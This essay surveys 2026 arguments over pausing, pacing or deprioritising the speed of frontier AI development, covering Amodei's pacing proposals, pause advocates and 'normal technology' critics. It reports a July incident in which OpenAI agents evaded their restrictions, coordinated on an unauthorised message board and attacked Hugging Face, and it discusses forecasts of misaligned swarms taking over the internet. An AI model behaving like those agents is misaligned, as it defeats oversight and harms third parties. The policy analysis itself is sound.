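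Headlines then make the claim stronger. According to the subtitle of *Driverless*, a top researcher says that "AI will probably kill most of us". In the passages that Wells quotes, Christiano said that a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible, and that many people would be reasonably likely to die if it happened. Those statements imply a lower probability than the subtitle does, and fewer deaths. But Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, so the subtitle had some basis in what he said.

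Probability figures make the danger sound as if someone had measured it. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is for three years of development at full speed. His other figure, nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, is for the next year, and he expects it to be significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Quoted without their periods and assumptions, the two figures look as if he changed his mind. Irving says of his 50 percent, "I’m not claiming precision", and explains that the figure reflects basic disagreements that nobody has resolved. Putting it into a table like Bostrom's would therefore give a launch date far more exact than his estimate supports.

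Small probabilities can be just as persuasive when the stakes are large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) describes the argument that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could cut the risk by 0.1 percent. That result depends entirely on the 0.1 percent, which nobody can check. Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. The same information can easily be presented to reassure. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) told readers that they should make the most of it, since humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 were almost 90 percent.

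Advocates also compare AI with emergencies that people already know how to handle. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, introduces the Sanders bill with the phrase "You hit the brakes". Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, tells governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Sanders himself points to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Brakes suggest a single driver in control, and no one has that much control over AI. The nuclear comparison is better because it involves rivals who reached agreement despite distrusting each other. However, Reagan and Gorbachev gave up weapons that their governments owned and could count, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require private companies to give up something that they haven't built and expect to profit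 from.

Much of the case rests on insiders' authority. Irving opens his essay by citing his years at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute. Headlines called Christiano an "OpenAI board member", although he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* led with a departing Anthropic researcher. Such people have seen systems and safety plans that outsiders haven't, and a warning that could harm their own employer deserves some extra weight. But reporters seek out alarmed insiders, so the headlines are a poor guide to what most insiders believe.

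In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. It is fair to suspect such motives in an executive who warns of disaster and keeps building, but they hardly fit the engineers who endorsed a bill that could send their bosses to prison.

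### "Pause to do what?"

In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised alarmism about AI that offers no solutions (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A month earlier, Patel had made a more precise version of this complaint to Sanders. In his post of 3 September, Sanders described a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI models working on their own, got around their restrictions. Around 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders used Patel's description of how the agents had organised themselves, and concluded that AI development should pause at once.

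Patel objected to being cited in support of a pause. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) recounts the exchange, in which he asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion if developers used it to make sure that the AIs about to start the explosion were well monitored, well aligned and able to align their successors. He doubted that a global pause could last, and worried about the computing infrastructure that would build up in the meantime.

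Christiano's answer is that labs should use a pause to fix their security. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated" intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a lab with such poor security builds something dangerous and then slows down, a rival can steal it and carry on. Patel's later pause would therefore fail unless the labs secured their systems first, and any algorithms they discovered in the meantime could be stolen too. This seems the best reply to Patel, because it gives labs something specific to do during the pause and a way to tell when they have done it. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

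Lifland would use the time for diplomacy. An early pause would help show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Hendrycks would have the labs make existing models more reliable and help patch critical infrastructure. That work is useful but does not obviously require a halt in training.

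None of these answers deals with the accumulating chips or the leap that Bostrom fears when a pause ends. Hendrycks's plan might make the leap bigger, because the companies would keep earning money from their existing models and could spend it on data centres. A long pause would also need either a limit on computing power or a gradual restart.

### Surveillance, and calling a pause too soon

The surveillance a ban would need depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. Hodak warned of a surveillance state in reply to Hendrycks, who wants to stop only the biggest training runs. Few companies can afford those, so inspectors would have few sites to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit far lower. They suggest in their book that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Enforcing that would mean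 inspecting many more businesses, and some homes.

Enforcement gets harder over time under either plan. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, developers need less equipment to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller machines. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against the first few years of a pause on large runs and much stronger against a ban lasting decades. Christiano's halt raises a different problem, because inspectors can't easily detect when a researcher has a new idea. He relies on consent instead, and thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

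Some people who fear superintelligence think it is too early to stop. Patel published the Kokotajlo and Erdil debate under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". If a pause passed without visible disaster, voters might decide the danger had been invented and refuse a second pause when it mattered more. Warnings that give dates carry a similar risk. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), Soares says AI could cause human extinction within a decade and has not paid into his retirement account for ten years. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the coming year at about 10 percent, so he expects none, but if none happens, many people will say he was wrong.

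The history so far gives this worry only modest support. Developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 after 2023 and civilisation survived, yet the next statement made a stronger demand and attracted more signatures. But that was only a request, and the public gave up nothing for it. An actual pause would mean losing jobs, investment and perhaps medicines, and people would be less forgiving if it seemed pointless.

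Advocates answer that the alternative is worse. Irving expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, so a government that waits for everyone to understand the danger may wait too long. That is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it could justify a pause at almost any date. A pause with a specific purpose is easier to defend against the charge of raising a false alarm. If the labs spent a year on Christiano's security work and the danger then proved to be exaggerated, their systems would still be better protected against theft.

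## The case for pacing

People who want to pace AI share many of the fears behind the calls to stop it, but they think a halt would fail or sacrifice too much. The word "pacing" became widely known on 28 July 2026 through the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatures at first and later 1,386. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the first signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

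The signatories reasoned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the technology and institutions to slow everyone down together don't exist yet. So the signatories wanted US support for developing the tools, but didn't specify what the tools would be or who would decide to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

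### What changed Amodei's mind

Less than seven weeks later, in September, Amodei proposed to start slowing AI down. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had complained that politics moved too slowly for AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm just as misaligned and much more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other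 companies, including his own, and he wanted all developers to act as if this one had happened at their own company.

The incident alarmed others too. Connor Martin, a national security fellow who answered questions for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, put it first among three causes of the shift in public opinion. The others were evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and everyday experience with AI. The technology analyst Michael Parekh was calmer. His *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) describes the July swarm as growing pains and calls the botnet forecast a testable claim with a deadline. The forecast is harder to test than Parekh suggests, because Amodei predicted what a swarm could do. If the internet is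 still working in September 2027, he can reply that the capability existed and the safeguards held.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Patel makes the same objection to Sanders. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

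This argument is persuasive about alignment research, but the 2023 letter's signers also wanted time to write shared safety rules, and that work could have started when models were much weaker. Amodei himself lists public deliberation as one use of extra time today.

### Three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedding outside evaluators in each company. He suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Parekh's summary, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove passages for security, legal, commercial or confidentiality reasons, but the evaluators could say publicly when a removal mattered. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

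For the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei prefers capability "checkpoints" to a limit on computing power, which he thinks companies could game more easily. At one such checkpoint, a model able to break out of common sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI, would need certified alignment properties before release. The law is an obstacle because governments are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had just raised as a possibility. Amodei asks for government mediation and an antitrust waiver.

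The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible. He expects that it would be hard to give a global body for testing models before release any real power. He thinks a speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the Cold War arms treaties, is at the edge of what is possible, and that a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

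His figures make the third step more important than its position suggests. By his own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the November passage in which he says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, half the year or two he hopes to gain. The rest has to come from a bigger lead or a deal with China. He wants both, and would widen the lead by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and cracking down on smuggling and model theft. Lifland, who thinks safety needs many years rather than one or two, concludes that the United States probably needs the deal.

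### What the other leaders endorsed

Musk quoted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", endorsing the whole proposal without making any commitment. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and made one commitment, that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. In these posts, none of the three mentioned checkpoints or a deal with China, or gave a figure for how much slower a company should go.

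Altman added the following evening that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it is less clear that it can make an agreement with rivals about speed without waiting. Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all may be better off if every company slows down than if none does, but each gains most by carrying on while the others slow. Altman had promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't require the companies to solve this dilemma.

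David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go further and pace themselves voluntarily. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get regulation that serves their interests. The White House and Beijing responded coolly.

### The November follow-up

On 30 November, eleven weeks after the first essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

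1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
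5. The government paces the frontier. As Lifland quotes him, Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to. He would also let the government block releases, and even internal training and use, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

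Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statements that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

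### What the word permits

Runners who pace themselves still intend to finish, so anyone who adopts the word "pacing" for AI has accepted that development should continue and can argue only about its speed. This is a large part of the word's appeal, because both an accelerationist like Rao and Leo Gao, who fears for humanity's survival, could accept it.

Calling for "pacing" also places a speaker between two extremes. Amodei describes Anthropic's history as a "middle way" between withholding AI's benefits and building it recklessly, and Altman spoke of "a narrow middle path". The middle depends on which extremes a speaker chooses. On a scale from full speed to a ten-year pause, a slowdown of a few months is very close to full speed, but "pacing" makes it sound like a compromise.

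During a pause, a company has to stop training its largest models. A company pacing itself can train a bigger model than ever, release it, sell shares to the public and use its existing models to design better ones, as long as it moves more slowly than it might have. Since nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone, it could describe almost any year of progress as paced. Amodei wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast". His November figures are an improvement because they let evaluators check whether Anthropic waited 14 days, when they can't easily tell whether it is going slower than it would like.

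Amodei and his critics use different metaphors for the same slowdown. He calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that operators lower to slow the chain reaction. Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said the driver slowed to 85 km/h, not 50.

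Reactor operators have instruments and know roughly where the danger begins. A driver in fog near a cliff lacks that knowledge, and slowing down may only delay the fall. The control rod is a fair comparison for slowing AI development if researchers learn enough from each new model to see danger coming, because they would then have time to react. But if a model could pass their tests and still be beyond their control, they would need to stop before building it.

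### Self-interest, and who should decide

Several people questioned the companies' motives. Vice President Vance said their requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat" (something that protects a business from competitors). Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the proposal might be sincere but thought the extra time would be strategically useful to the leading labs.

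Ben Goertzel has worked on AGI since before the field had that name. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he says that Amodei's worry is real but mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He sees people as shifting coalitions of motives who explain their actions with whatever story protects their self-image. On this view, Amodei could believe every word of his essay and still have arrived at a plan that suits Anthropic. Goertzel applies the same view to the rivalry between the United States and China, and to himself.

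This is a good reason not to rely on Amodei's account of his own motives, but it applies to nearly everybody, including people who want AI built faster. It also doesn't settle whether the plan is good. Self-interest matters most where outsiders can't check a company's claims, for instance about whether a model is safe enough to release.

The financial evidence is mixed. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If that is the real reason, OpenAI is accepting a large financial cost for safety. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay appeared, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

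Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by Anthropic have neither guaranteed access nor the threat of fines behind them. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's backers. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the company's fraud.

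Amodei can answer the point about power. In September he already wanted governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the November principles would make them compulsory everywhere and give government the power to block a model. A law would not solve the problem of pay, or remove Karpf's deeper worry that the company being regulated is drafting the rules. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discussed a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no bill. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the law. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions. The change, if it was one, is a reason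 to keep examining the company's drafts as closely as its essays.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter post about his article, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei's whole strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", assumes that they sometimes can be. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits join because of it, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become interested in the practice too. Altman promised evaluators within hours of Anthropic doing so, which fits this account well. But the mechanism works best for practices whose benefits in recruits and reputation outweigh their drawbacks. A company that slows down loses customers to those that don't, so competition is much less likely to spread slowdowns, and Amodei himself turns to legislation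 for them.

### Whether pacing would be enough

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work can make AI safer, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He disputes Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Amodei gives no argument for it. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the Race to the Top, which draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is not worth doing if even the best company's safety is "woefully inadequate", as he thinks it is. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

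The AI Futures Project modelled the measures and estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. Waiting periods cause a longer delay because they apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to extend the estimates to superintelligence, so its figures are not an independent check.

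| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, which he describes as highly uncertain, and they assume that developers keep to the wait throughout. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, delaying it by a year would require waiting about six months after every new model.

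Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because he is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is measuring how much the world gains from it. A company that slows down alone may give up much of its lead and postpone the danger by only days, which is a strong argument for requiring all the companies to slow down together.

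Defenders of Anthropic also say that critics consider the delay in isolation. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic wants the extra weeks mainly for security and alignment, and Christiano would want a pause to improve security. If the work makes the next model much harder to steal, it is worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

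Some of Anthropic's critics concede part of its case. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the strategy deeply flawed and expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety work, but grants that commercial success gives the company influence over policy and that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Lifland would rather pause, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it as practice. He also supports the longer waiting period, though he wants it extended further. Amodei's proposal would let the agency extend the wait well beyond 90 days, but neither the agency nor the law that would give it this power exists yet.

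## The case that speed is the wrong question

Amodei, Irving and Bostrom disagree about how fast frontier models should improve, but all three treat the question as very important. Others think it gets too much attention, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Someone who expects AI to change society over decades has very different concerns from someone who fears an engineered virus next year, but both may think people talk too much about the intelligence explosion.

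### Effects follow adoption

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known argument of this kind, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word does not mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

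"AI as Normal Technology" separates stages that public argument often treats as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice and improvement because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

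Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so they call the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they made the milder claim that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop, because governments, companies and users have many chances to intervene later. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to cope with unforeseen harms.

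The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a later reply by its members, argues that adoption is already fast, citing a study in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count people who use AI for anything. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. Both figures are old now, but the objection to counting every user alike still stands.

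In a joint statement in Asterisk, the two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they defined as AI able to learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They still disagree about how soon such systems will come and whether slow institutions would hold them back.

Watters (2026) pointed out in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the word "normal" is itself a frame. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to signal an alternative to the superintelligence view. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell admired the phrase as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" but expected people to misread it. One possible misreading is that AI needs no new laws, though the reviewer notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes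 and lost jobs.

### How the thesis has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow but did not predict slow invention, so the many startling new models do not refute them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI researchers, the public and expert forecasters had all expected slower progress.

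Some of their supporting claims are easier to check. In a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments in which scientists connect unrelated fields. He called this a hypothesis and allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported. That problem is far too central to mathematics to count as a narrow exception. Narayanan had illustrated his point with a quip by Patel, who by November was crediting AI with a "superhuman capacity to connect ideas", in a passage quoted by Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

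Narayanan's distinction between work that a computer can check and work that it can't has held up better. The Riemann proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but most jobs have no comparable way to check the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when their team asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

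Reliability has also lagged. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time. A business can use only the first kind unsupervised. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose steeply over about two years, while reliability gained only five or ten percentage points. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies.

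The biggest change is in how they treat recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it and that their thesis would hold even if it happened, though they conceded in a footnote that it would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, he and his colleagues founded a research organisation, STABL, and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. This weakens their case for ignoring speed, because if self-improvement could make the framework wrong, it matters how quickly companies approach it.

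### Attackers, defenders and what to speed up

The argument that adoption is slow applies better to benefits than to harms. A criminal can start using an AI model at once, while a hospital has to test it and train its staff first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported that the US government and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to resist quantum computers) after recent advances in cryptography. Replacing old codes in thousands of organisations is the kind of slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and anyone able to break those codes can do so before the replacement is finished.

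In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin argued for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He held that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, because some inventions favour attackers and others favour defenders. He wanted people to deliberately speed up the defensive ones, including vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He also preferred defences that do not concentrate power in a government or company. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) raised a similar question about science in general, asking how civilisation can benefit from new knowledge while supplying enough safety to flourish.

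*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, which is that AI is not normal and so the West can't risk slowing its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

Defensive technologies are often hard to identify. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them, so much depends on who gets the model first and how fast they act. Better vaccines and software also may not be enough against a superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if milder measures, such as legal liability, proved too weak. He had set out to change the direction of technology, but here he suggested building the capacity for one of the most drastic slowdowns anyone has proposed, a cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's available computing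 power for a year or two at a critical moment.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, is also more worried about attackers than about the intelligence explosion. He writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. The longer he listens, the more he doubts that this is the right discussion.

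Smith considers biological danger the most pressing. Viruses often kill as a by-product of reproducing, but Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, warn that people could use AI to make pathogens designed to kill. They take the recent wave of cyberattacks as evidence that plenty of people would try. A model could help with this without being able to improve itself, so the danger remains even if the sceptics are right to doubt an intelligence explosion. It is therefore a mistake to feel safe because progress looks gradual.

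This is a strong reason to work on biosecurity whatever happens to frontier AI, but a weaker reason to stop debating how fast AI should progress. Faster progress would bring dangerous biological abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare vaccines and detection systems. An intelligence explosion would shorten that time further.

### Who benefits and who governs

Other critics object that arguments about speed leave out whom AI is for. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, proposes "public interest AI" as the inverse of accelerationism. This approach would make progress more equitable, sustainable and democratically accountable, and align AI with public values instead of private interests alone. Rapid development under democratic control might meet that standard, but a company that slowed down only to protect its profits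 would not. Karpf's objection to letting the industry choose its own supervisors is similar.

This approach would examine, for example, the training data discussed in a column in Prospect. In 2023, the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI analysed text from 15 million websites that Google and Meta had used to train models, and found that patents, Wikipedia and large American and British newspapers were among the leading sources. The columnist worries that models absorb the biases of such material, including the tendency on Wikipedia to judge women less "notable" than men with comparable careers. Delaying training by a year would not remove those biases if the text stayed the same.

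Public interest AI is less helpful for choosing a speed. It specifies who should make the choice, but people disagree about public values, and a democratic majority might want either new medicines quickly or a long pause.

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres have a more hostile explanation for the narrowness of the public argument. They say that accelerationists and doomers share a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Prospect's column explains that Torres regards the first four as forms of transhumanism, the belief that people can overcome their biological limits. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists to do the most good they can, and longtermists to protect people in the distant future. On this account, accelerationists rush towards a technological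 utopia and doomers fear that AI will prevent it, while both neglect the people existing systems harm. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and urged developers to build systems for well-defined purposes instead of AGI.

In a 2023 rebuttal, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together movements with very different politics, leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hopes for technology, and connects the movements much as a conspiracy theory would. Many effective altruists, for instance, donate to fight malaria or improve animal welfare, which have little to do with a utopia of digital minds.

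Gebru and Torres are right that the camps share some history. Bostrom wrote a founding book on the dangers of superintelligence and, twelve years later, a paper that accelerationists can cite. Andreessen has accepted the label "TESCREAList". But ideas with bad origins can still be true, and the arguments about speed do not depend on this history. In his 2026 calculation, Bostrom counts only people alive now, and a large enough risk can still justify waiting. The religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence probably did not do so out of transhumanism.

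Kapoor and colleagues also find that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both assume a sufficiently capable AI will overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. This criticism is more useful than the TESCREAL one because it concerns a claim about causes, which evidence can settle. Researchers can check whether better models are shortening drug trials or changing how courts work.

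### Has the two-camp picture collapsed?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, thinks events have already discredited the choice between accelerationists and doomers. He wrote in May, in *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), that the debate had changed within days. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that attackers with little skill could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for extensive cyberattacks, and both companies withheld general access. The White House, whose earlier policy Frazier sums up as "AI everywhere, now", was considering reviews of models before release.

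Frazier calls the binary "always a false choice". A person can want AI to spread quickly and still not want powerful hacking tools on sale while hospitals and water systems can't defend against them. He wants Congress to make vetting mandatory, because he thinks the president has no authority to impose it alone. He would also give government testers more money and staff, and put expiry dates on the rules so that they don't stay fixed on old threats.

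Frazier's argument succeeds against the binary as he defines it, in which doomers are people who demand extensive testing before release. But Hendrycks and Sanders want far more than that, and agreeing to test finished models doesn't settle whether companies should train stronger ones. By September, Sanders was calling for a pause and Sacks was warning that slowing down would help America's adversaries, so the dispute over speed had clearly continued. Frazier also denies that his approach is "a brake on progress", though a mandatory review would delay at least some releases.

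### When speed cannot be avoided

Many decisions about AI, such as which scheduling system a hospital should use or how to draft a law on deepfakes, do not depend on how fast the frontier moves. But a company that is ready to begin a training run has to decide whether to start now or wait. Anthropic faced that choice in November and waited. An elected board, which supporters of public interest AI might prefer to have in charge, would also have had to choose a date. The board could use Buterin's distinction between attack and defence to ask how long defenders needed, but it would still be deciding how long to wait.

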